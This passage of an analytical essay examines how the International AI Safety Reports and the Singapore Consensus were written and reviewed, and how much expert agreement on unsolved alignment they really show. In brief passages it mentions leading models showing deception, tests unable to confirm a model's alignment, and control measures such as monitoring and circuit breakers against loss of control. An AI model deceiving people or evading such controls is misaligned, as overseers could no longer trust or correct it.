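1. A team of more than 30 people, under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, writes the text.
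2. Outside specialists read early drafts.
3. The writers combine the drafts, and three groups review the result: the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
4. The writers, the leads and Bengio consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate".

Nobody outside the writing team has to approve the final text. Bengio and colleagues add that the Panel "provided technical feedback only", presumably to make clear that its members were not endorsing policies. This restriction would not have stopped a Panel member from disputing a claim about whether alignment methods work, because such a claim is technical.

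The 2026 Report names 24 Senior Advisers, 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and some 70 informal reviewers, but it does not say which parts each reviewer read. Few can have read everything closely. The economist David Autor, for example, is known for his work on jobs and automation, and probably had more to say about the labour market than about goal misgeneralisation.

The list of informal reviewers includes Micah Carroll, one of three researchers who argued in 2026 that bugs had undermined the human-feedback experiment by Wen and colleagues. The 2026 Report uses that experiment to illustrate goal misspecification. Nothing public shows whether Carroll read that passage, or whether he already knew about the bugs when he commented, so his presence on the list cannot count as support for the Report's use of the experiment. The same is true of every other reviewer and passage.

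### Full discretion and the disclaimer

All three Reports state that the experts writing them, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that it was important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. Under the procedures, the Chair makes the final decision when the writers disagree.

Bengio's authority matters most where the Reports discuss research that he leads. The 2026 Report includes non-agentic AI among the promising ways to address misalignment, and its contributor list gives LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop such systems, as one of his affiliations. The procedures require transparency about contributors' interests, so readers can see this interest, but not how the writing team handled it.

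Governments chose the Panel's members but did not decide the content of the text. Some nominees were officials, such as Denise Wong of Singapore's IMDA, and others were academics or worked in industry.

Writers nevertheless often describe the Reports as backed by governments. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in the Singapore Consensus that 33 governments backed the International AI Safety Report, a number that appears to include 30 countries plus the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. A year later, Casper and Mindermann wrote of 29 national governments. "Backed" is a fair word for supporting the project and nominating a reviewer, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that 29 governments had agreed that alignment is an open problem.

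The Interim Report and the 2025 edition both carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", or of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition changes the wording to "does not necessarily represent".

The older version is odd if taken literally. Bengio had final authority over the wording, so it would be surprising if the 2025 Report did not represent his views at all. The newer version is more sensible, because many contributors may agree with what they helped to write, though readers can't assume that any particular one does. Geoffrey Hinton, a Senior Adviser in 2026, may well think that alignment is unsolved, but the evidence for that has to come from his own statements.

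Documents by large groups often carry a disclaimer, so this one is not a sign of hidden disagreement either. The opening pages of the 2025 Report are better evidence. The contributors write there that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways of mitigating risks. They do not say which questions they mean, but these could include questions about alignment methods, which are a way of mitigating risks.

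### Company reviewers

For the Interim Report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He took comments from only a few civil society organisations. The exclusion did not apply to governments' nominees to the Panel, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony.

In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. He wrote that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and did much of the research on assessing and reducing risks.

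Fourteen companies are listed as reviewers of the 2025 Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. OpenAI is not listed, although its o3 results prompted Bengio's late note on new capabilities. The 2026 list includes OpenAI but not Zhipu.ai.

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to dislike the statement that no current method can "reliably" prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, but it appeared in the first edition they reviewed. The Interim Report, which they had not reviewed, made the milder general statement that all available methods have limitations. Letting companies comment evidently did not prevent stronger criticism of their products.

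That is mild evidence for the sentence, since knowledgeable readers with a motive to attack it had the opportunity. The evidence would be stronger if their comments were public. The writers may have overruled objections, or the readers may have had none, which would not be surprising, because several of these companies publish research on how their own models fail.

### Ciarán Seoighe's two notes

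The Interim Report has an annex called "Differing views" for objections that remained after the Panel had seen the near-final text. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who then worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

In his first note, he called the report's tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as not predetermined, but he thought its language could make readers think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

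In the second note, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects society, in areas such as education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, from a socio-technical as well as a technical perspective. He also wanted them to consider the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce these risks, along with technical solutions. Finally, he called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission and asked that future editions cover them and how they can reduce risks before developers build and deploy AI systems.

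Neither note disputes what the Interim Report says about the limits of alignment methods. The complaint about tone comes closest, because whether readers think anything can be done depends partly on how the report describes the available safeguards. But Seoighe did not identify a passage he thought was false. Someone can agree that no technique offers quantitative guarantees and still think a report should put more emphasis on what people can do about it.

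The second note is even weaker evidence of dissent on alignment. Seoighe wanted regulation and rights assessments alongside technical solutions, and someone who doubted that technical methods were enough would have good reason to want the same.

It is unclear how far Seoighe's requests influenced later editions. The opening pages of the 2025 Report include a new sentence stating that "Most of the time, in most applications" AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. That would be a natural response to a complaint about gloom, but Bengio does not explain why he added it. The 2026 Report, which focuses more narrowly on emerging risks, moved further from what Seoighe wanted on rights.

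### Whether later Panel members could record dissent

Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 Report has a "Differing views" annex. This is strong evidence that no Panel member recorded a formal objection, though not quite proof, because the procedures also allow objections to be recorded in footnotes.

The option was certainly available for the 2025 edition. The detailed rules applied to the first two versions of the report, the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and the UK government (2025) confirmed that the 2025 Report followed them.

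It is less clear whether dissenting views could be noted in the 2026 edition. The procedures called for a review of the rules before any further reports. In July 2025 the British government updated its web page on the procedures and Bengio's Panel. The page looked ahead to the second Report and still said that dissenting views could be noted, which suggests the option had survived. However, the only change recorded that month was to the list of members, so the description may have been left over from the year before. Bengio and colleagues do not mention the option when they describe the 2026 review.

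Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in July 2025, when work on the 2026 Report was under way. If he stayed on the Panel until the end, he saw a draft that covered less of what he had asked for, but he did not attach a note. He may have changed his mind, accepted that other bodies would cover the subject, or decided that one public objection was enough.

### Why the United States is not on the 2026 list

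The United States had a nominee on the Panel for most of the series, and then its name disappeared.

| Date | Source | United States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim Report | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| January 2025 | 2025 Report | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| July 2025 | Panel membership page | Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | No countries named, but the Panel has members from 30 countries |
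| February 2026 | 2026 Report | Not among the 29 countries named |

The July 2025 membership page for Bengio's Panel lists 30 countries, and the 2026 Report names all of them except the United States. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) also give 29 countries, plus the three international organisations, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website. The change is easy to miss in the Report itself because it refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", counting both together. Bengio's Second Key Update still gave 30 countries, so the United States probably left the list between November and February, unless that figure was out of date.

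Bengio confirmed to the press in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition. He said it had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. It is unclear what signing would have involved, since the 2024 procedures mention no signatures and the disclaimer already stated that the text did not represent any government's views.

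American officials may have objected to something in the Report, or the government may have been withdrawing from international projects of this kind whatever they contained. The timing fits the second explanation well, since the United States left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The United States took a similar position on another scientific body for AI, a new United Nations panel. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members and strongly objected to the panel's creation. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The United States objected to the panel's existence rather than to any scientific finding.

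No one has published an American objection to what the 2026 Report says about alignment. It would therefore be speculation to infer from the missing name that the United States rejects the "open scientific problem" sentence, or to claim that it accepts the sentence. The United States commented on earlier versions, so some of the final wording may reflect its suggestions.

Readers can also infer little about American experts from the missing name. Writers from American universities and research organisations worked on the 2026 Report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

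### How participants revised the Singapore Consensus

An eight-member planning committee drafted the 2025 Consensus: Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. All conference participants could comment on the draft, in writing or in person. Five writing coordinators managed the revisions. They were Tegmark, two IMDA officials, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper. Casper had also worked on the 2025 Report, and Mindermann had been its scientific lead.

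For the 2026 edition, the committee grew to 14. All eight original members stayed, and the new ones included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. The lead writers were Casper, Mindermann, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. They updated the 2025 text and again sent the draft to the committee and all participants for several rounds of comments.

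Song and colleagues write that they designed the document to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and Casper and Mindermann repeat the phrase. If several participants dislike a claim, writers with this aim can delete it, weaken it, or turn it into a request for more research, which is easier for everyone to accept.

The claims that survive such a process are probably acceptable to most of the people involved. But the process removes evidence of disagreement, so readers can't tell from the final version what was contested. For example, the 2026 edition dropped Ashby's Law and the entry on corrigibility. Participants may have objected to them, or the writers may have needed the space for societal resilience.

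The two editions' accounts of the process also leave out what happened when participants could not agree. They do not mention a vote, a person with the final say, or a way to record dissent. The International AI Safety Reports have clearer rules on all of this.

A participant's name on the list of contributors is also not clear evidence that they agree with every sentence, since someone could attend, comment on one chapter and ignore the rest. Both editions describe the list as naming the conference participants who contributed. Song and colleagues add that contributors express views in their individual capacities, which do not necessarily reflect those of their employers, so a Google DeepMind researcher's name on the list is not a statement by Google DeepMind.

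SCAI says on its website that it still welcomes researchers' views on the 2025 Consensus, but the page includes neither the consultation draft nor the participants' comments. At least one organised attempt to gather criticism followed publication. Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* is an invitation to a workshop in Singapore, held with two other AI safety organisations and supported by IMDA, where participants were to discuss what was working and what was missing. The invitation shows that the organisers wanted to hear objections, but it does not record any.

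### Objections that would leave no trace

No contributor to any of these documents appears to have publicly described an argument over the wording on alignment. Contributors' comments on the drafting are mostly general. Bengio praised the "collaborative spirit" of the experts behind the Interim Report, while acknowledging that the field was far from a consensus on many important questions. In the 2025 edition, he thanked companies and civil society groups for feedback that had made it more comprehensive. Chairs usually say such things in forewords, so these remarks don't indicate whether the review was easy or difficult.

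Reviewers may have challenged the claims without leaving any trace in the published texts, because when an objection succeeds, the writers change the text and only the new version appears. As a hypothetical example, suppose a draft of the 2025 Report had said that no method can prevent unsafe outputs, and a reviewer pointed out that many methods often do. Adding "reliably" would have answered the objection, and readers would see no sign of the dispute.

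Unsuccessful objections from Senior Advisers, companies or the writers could also go unrecorded, because only Panel members had a right to a printed note of dissent. Even Panel members had reasons not to use that right. Many worked for governments or public bodies, so a public dissent might have looked like an official position. Others may have thought a disagreement over one sentence was not worth an annex.

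The Interim Report's contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed, but only one of the 32 Panel members had objections in the annex. This suggests that dissenting notes were rare even when people disagreed.

A hypothetical example shows how much one can infer from the missing annex. If three Panel members thought the passage on alignment was wrong, and each independently had a 10% chance of asking for a note, the probability of no notes appearing would be about 73%. With 15 such members, it would be about 21%. With three members who each had a 50% chance of asking, it would be about 13%. The absence of notes is therefore decent evidence that there was no strong, widespread opposition on the Panel over alignment, but it doesn't rule out disagreement by a few members.

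The same reasoning limits what a sceptic can claim. The fact that people could have objected privately is not evidence that they did, and there is no reason to assume that any who objected thought the text too pessimistic. Someone might have wanted the 2026 Report to be more alarming, and complained that "potentially promising directions" was too favourable a description of existing research. Only the drafts and the reviewers' comments could show how often people made either complaint, and what the writers did in response.

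## How much expert agreement the documents show

There is a reasonable case that the experts behind these documents agree that alignment is unsolved, but they have not jointly agreed to that statement in public. Journalists and officials often introduce the documents by the number of experts involved, usually about 100, which makes it easy to claim that 100 experts agree on this point.

### What the contributors' silence is worth

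People with opposed views about AI worked on the same texts. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement described earlier, was a Senior Adviser to both full Reports. So was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who considers catastrophic misalignment speculative. His co-author Sayash Kapoor belonged to both writing groups. Song and colleagues list contributors to the 2025 Consensus from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Government employees from Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed, and employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined in 2026. None of these people appears to have publicly rejected what the documents say about alignment.

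The contributors' silence is better evidence for some claims than for others. A reviewer who knew of a training method that reliably prevents unsafe outputs could have refuted the 2025 Report's "no current method" sentence by naming it, but a forecast about loss of control is harder to refute. Their silence is therefore decent evidence that no dependable method was publicly known, but weak evidence of how dangerous they think that is.

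The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that its contributors differ on some points but all believe that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary if people are to gain its benefits and limit its risks. Someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could readily accept that, so this shared belief doesn't show that the contributors agree alignment is unsolved. The disclaimers also make clear that working on a text doesn't mean endorsing every sentence in it.

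The number also includes people who did very different jobs. Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 Report, while the others advised them or commented on drafts. The Senior Advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, neither of whom specializes in alignment.

The contributors are also not a random sample of experts. Bengio appointed the Reports' writers and Senior Advisers, and the Singapore conferences drew heavily on organisations that work on AI safety. The 2026 Consensus names seven people affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models.

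Specialists know the methods and their failures best, which is a good reason to choose them. But people who expect alignment to be easy have less reason to specialise in it, so a group of specialists will probably underrepresent their view.

### The overlap between the two series

Many of the same people worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, so finding the same claim in both doesn't show that two groups of experts reached it separately.

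| | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Scientific adviser to the Chair | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group | Writing group | Contributor | Writing coordinator |
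| Stuart Russell | Senior Adviser | Senior Adviser | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior Adviser | Senior Adviser | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Dawn Song | Senior Adviser | No role | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Andrew Yao | Senior Adviser | Senior Adviser | No role | Steering committee |

Half of the eight-member committee that drafted the 2025 Consensus had just worked on the 2025 Report. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 Report, contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did two of the Report's three chapter leads.

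The texts also overlap. The 2025 Consensus describes expert opinion on loss of control by quoting the executive summary of the 2025 Report, which it credits. The three positions it gives therefore don't come from asking the people who met in Singapore. Both editions of the Consensus also cite the International AI Safety Report for the claim that current AI lacks the capabilities to cause a loss of control.

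The 2026 edition can properly draw on the Report, since it openly describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to it. But when one document quotes a statement from another, the two still provide only one piece of evidence, with the same weaknesses. Song and colleagues cite work by Wen for the claim that badly specified training can produce misleading statements, and Bengio's writing groups relied on Wen's disputed human-feedback experiment in both full Reports.

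### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is unsolved

Narayanan and Kapoor are a useful example for judging what a sceptic's contribution means, because they have written about alignment at length elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people should treat AI as an ordinary technology rather than as a potential superintelligence that might escape human control.

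Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic than the 2025 Report about using alignment to prevent misuse. They call training models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and think the weakness is inherent and probably impossible to fix. For example, a request for a persuasive email to a company's employee could be for marketing or for stealing a password. The model often cannot distinguish the two, because the rest of the plan exists only in the attacker's software. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and browser warnings. They add that they are not against alignment, which has reduced harmful and biased outputs and helped companies sell language models.

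They are much less worried about a misaligned system causing a catastrophe, which they call by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that organisations extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, not put it in charge of anything important. However, a deceptive system might behave well in these early trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call this an engineering problem, though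 an important one, and expect advances in AI to help developers detect it. Later evidence weakens this part of their argument most, because gradual trust depends on informative tests. In one case already described, Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not show whether a leading model was aligned.

None of this is a claim that alignment is solved. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that technical safety research tends to look like an unsolved problem when people judge it against the "fuzzy and unrealistic" goal of guaranteeing that a superintelligent AI shares human values. They think the same research has produced a great many useful ideas for making accidents less likely.

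Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to a direct statement in November 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article in the magazine Asterisk. Their co-authors had written the AI 2027 scenario and expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. According to an AI-generated abstract in the article's catalogue entry, under Kapoor (2025), the two groups agree that alignment remains unsolved, so safety cannot rely solely on how developers train their models. An automatic summary is weaker evidence than a quotation from the article, but it fits what Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their essay.

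Narayanan and Kapoor do dispute that safety depends on solving alignment. In their account, a loss of control takes two steps. AI first gains more power as it becomes more capable, then uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, using audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan addressed how prepared people are for catastrophic risks, writing "We have work to do but we're on track."

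*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, lists the claim that control without alignment is enough among six theses it rejects. The disagreement depends heavily on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, which they say makes control much more tractable. If they are wrong, their audits and circuit breakers would have to work against a system that understands these safeguards better than its operators do.

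Having Narayanan and Kapoor among the contributors therefore supports the claim that nobody has a reliable alignment method, but not the claim that people will lose control of AI unless someone finds one.

### Contributors who are more worried, or less

No contributor appears to have complained in print that the documents are too mild about alignment. The closest to such a complaint is a paper by Vincent Conitzer, a Senior Adviser to the 2026 Report, which uses fictional memoirs to explore what it would mean to align a being as far beyond its makers as humans are beyond ants. In one case, the alignment method prevents humans from investigating the world scientifically. One possible conclusion, he writes, is that many proposed approaches are misguided or "fall terribly short" for superintelligent AI.

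That is much stronger than the 2026 Report's "potentially promising directions". But Conitzer also suggests that the people pursuing these approaches may have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. He was not commenting on the Report, and someone could accept both texts, since a method that is promising for the next generation of models may still be hopeless for a superintelligence.

Another contributor, David Dalrymple, is a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He was a Senior Adviser to the 2025 Report and contributed to the 2025 Consensus. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has since lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The same article says that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies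 would be enough to keep AI under human control.

Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, but its article shows that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. Neither Report's section on loss of control includes this view. A list of contributors is also a poor guide to current opinion. Dalrymple is named on two documents from 2025, but his new estimate shows that his view of the danger has since changed a great deal.

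### Whether the documents focus on the wrong risks

Some outside critics object less to what AI safety experts claim than to what they choose to study. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that AI safety as a field has put existential, long-term and speculative risks ahead of harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different groups. They also think that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and that this may discourage others from taking part. They want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public.

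This criticism is partly right about the 2026 Report, which no longer covers bias or privacy. Bengio and colleagues explain the omission by saying that an assessment helps most where scientific understanding is weakest, because policymakers find it hardest to decide when to act there. The Report still has chapters on scams, jobs and human autonomy, and the first urgent priority in the 2026 Consensus is misuse, including AI-generated sexual abuse material. The gap between the critics and the documents on present harms is therefore smaller than the criticism suggests.

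The dispute is about which problems deserve attention and money, so someone can think alignment gets too much of both and still agree that no one has solved it.

### What surveys of AI researchers have asked

O'Donovan and colleagues also ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers with AI-related papers in an online repository. Of these, 7,595 began the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% matches the number who began, but the analysed responses came from about 4.3% of those invited.

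The sample included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences, though 75% said their jobs mostly involved AI. The survey was only in English. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, and 8% in China.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers into up to three categories each. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). "Alignment and control" accounted for 4.0%, or about 150 people, and existential risk for 3%. A summary of the survey in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* notes that more respondents worried about control or alignment than about existential risk, but that they were still a small part of the total.

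With such a low response rate, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. If researchers who worry most about alignment were twice as likely as others to respond, their true share would be about 2%, and if they were half as likely, nearly 8%. Either way, few AI researchers in 2024 would have named alignment as their greatest worry.

Respondents who named a different main worry may still have thought alignment was unsolved. The researchers' categories also separate concerns that the 2025 Report discusses together. Another 4.0% of answers were about performance, including AI that confidently gives wrong information, and 3.8% were about AI as a "black box". The 2025 Report includes both problems among its reasons for saying that developers cannot make their models reliable.

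O'Donovan and colleagues also review earlier surveys, including ones by Bao and colleagues, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Pew Research Center.

| Survey | Respondents | Question or topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | The one thing that worries them most | 4.0% alignment and control; 3% existential risk |
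| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists (8% response rate) | Perceived risks and benefits | 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| AAAI | 475 members | Whether scaling up current methods will produce artificial general intelligence | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts | AI's effects on society, and its regulation | More optimistic than the public, but like the public wanted more regulation |

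None of these results shows what share of researchers think developers can reliably align their models. The AAAI result comes closest, but it is about whether a certain kind of AI will arrive, and someone could expect that AI to arrive late and still doubt that anyone could align it.

The older and better-known AI Impacts survey of 2023 asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions hide how uncertain researchers are and treat them as if they could see the future. The AI Impacts survey also came before all five documents, so it is useful mainly as a record of opinion in 2023.

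A survey could test the claim about 100 experts directly. One question would be whether any existing method reliably makes today's most capable models behave as their developers intend, and a separate question would cover systems far beyond human ability. Most AI researchers may well consider alignment unsolved, but nobody has measured this.

### How journalists and officials describe the documents

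The German technology site heise online covered the 2026 Report under the headline *AI Safety Report 2026: Existing AI safety practices are insufficient*, which leaves out what the practices are insufficient for. Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards are improving but are not reliable enough for "many high-stakes settings". A technique could be too unreliable for use in a hospital but good enough for planning a holiday.

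The heise online article also says that AI has become better at operating autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". Readers would probably take this to mean that present systems pose the risk, because the article leaves out the Report's statement that they lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The article also says that the Report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content, but the Report mentions these only as examples of measures that build resilience. The article's English text is a translation from German, so some of the wording may have shifted.

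Song and colleagues record that more than 100 participants were "in attendance for discussion and feedback" at the conference for the 2025 Consensus. The technology site The Decoder wrongly presents these attendees as signatories of a joint appeal in its headline, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The article is otherwise mostly accurate, and it notes that methods for guaranteeing safety are at an early stage.

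Singapore's officials have also claimed more agreement than the text does. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they write that the Consensus "reflects shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* page describes over 100 of "the best global minds" who "demonstrate consensus" on research priorities. Song and colleagues claim only "broad consensus", which allows for participants who disagreed with some of the priorities. At least four of the listed contributors were officials from IMDA, the agency that helped write the document, so not all were outside experts.

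The Decoder and the Singapore officials at least describe agreement about research, and none of them claims that 100 experts declared alignment unsolved. That claim requires inferring what the researchers believe about alignment from which research is, in SCAI's words, "broadly agreed to be valuable".
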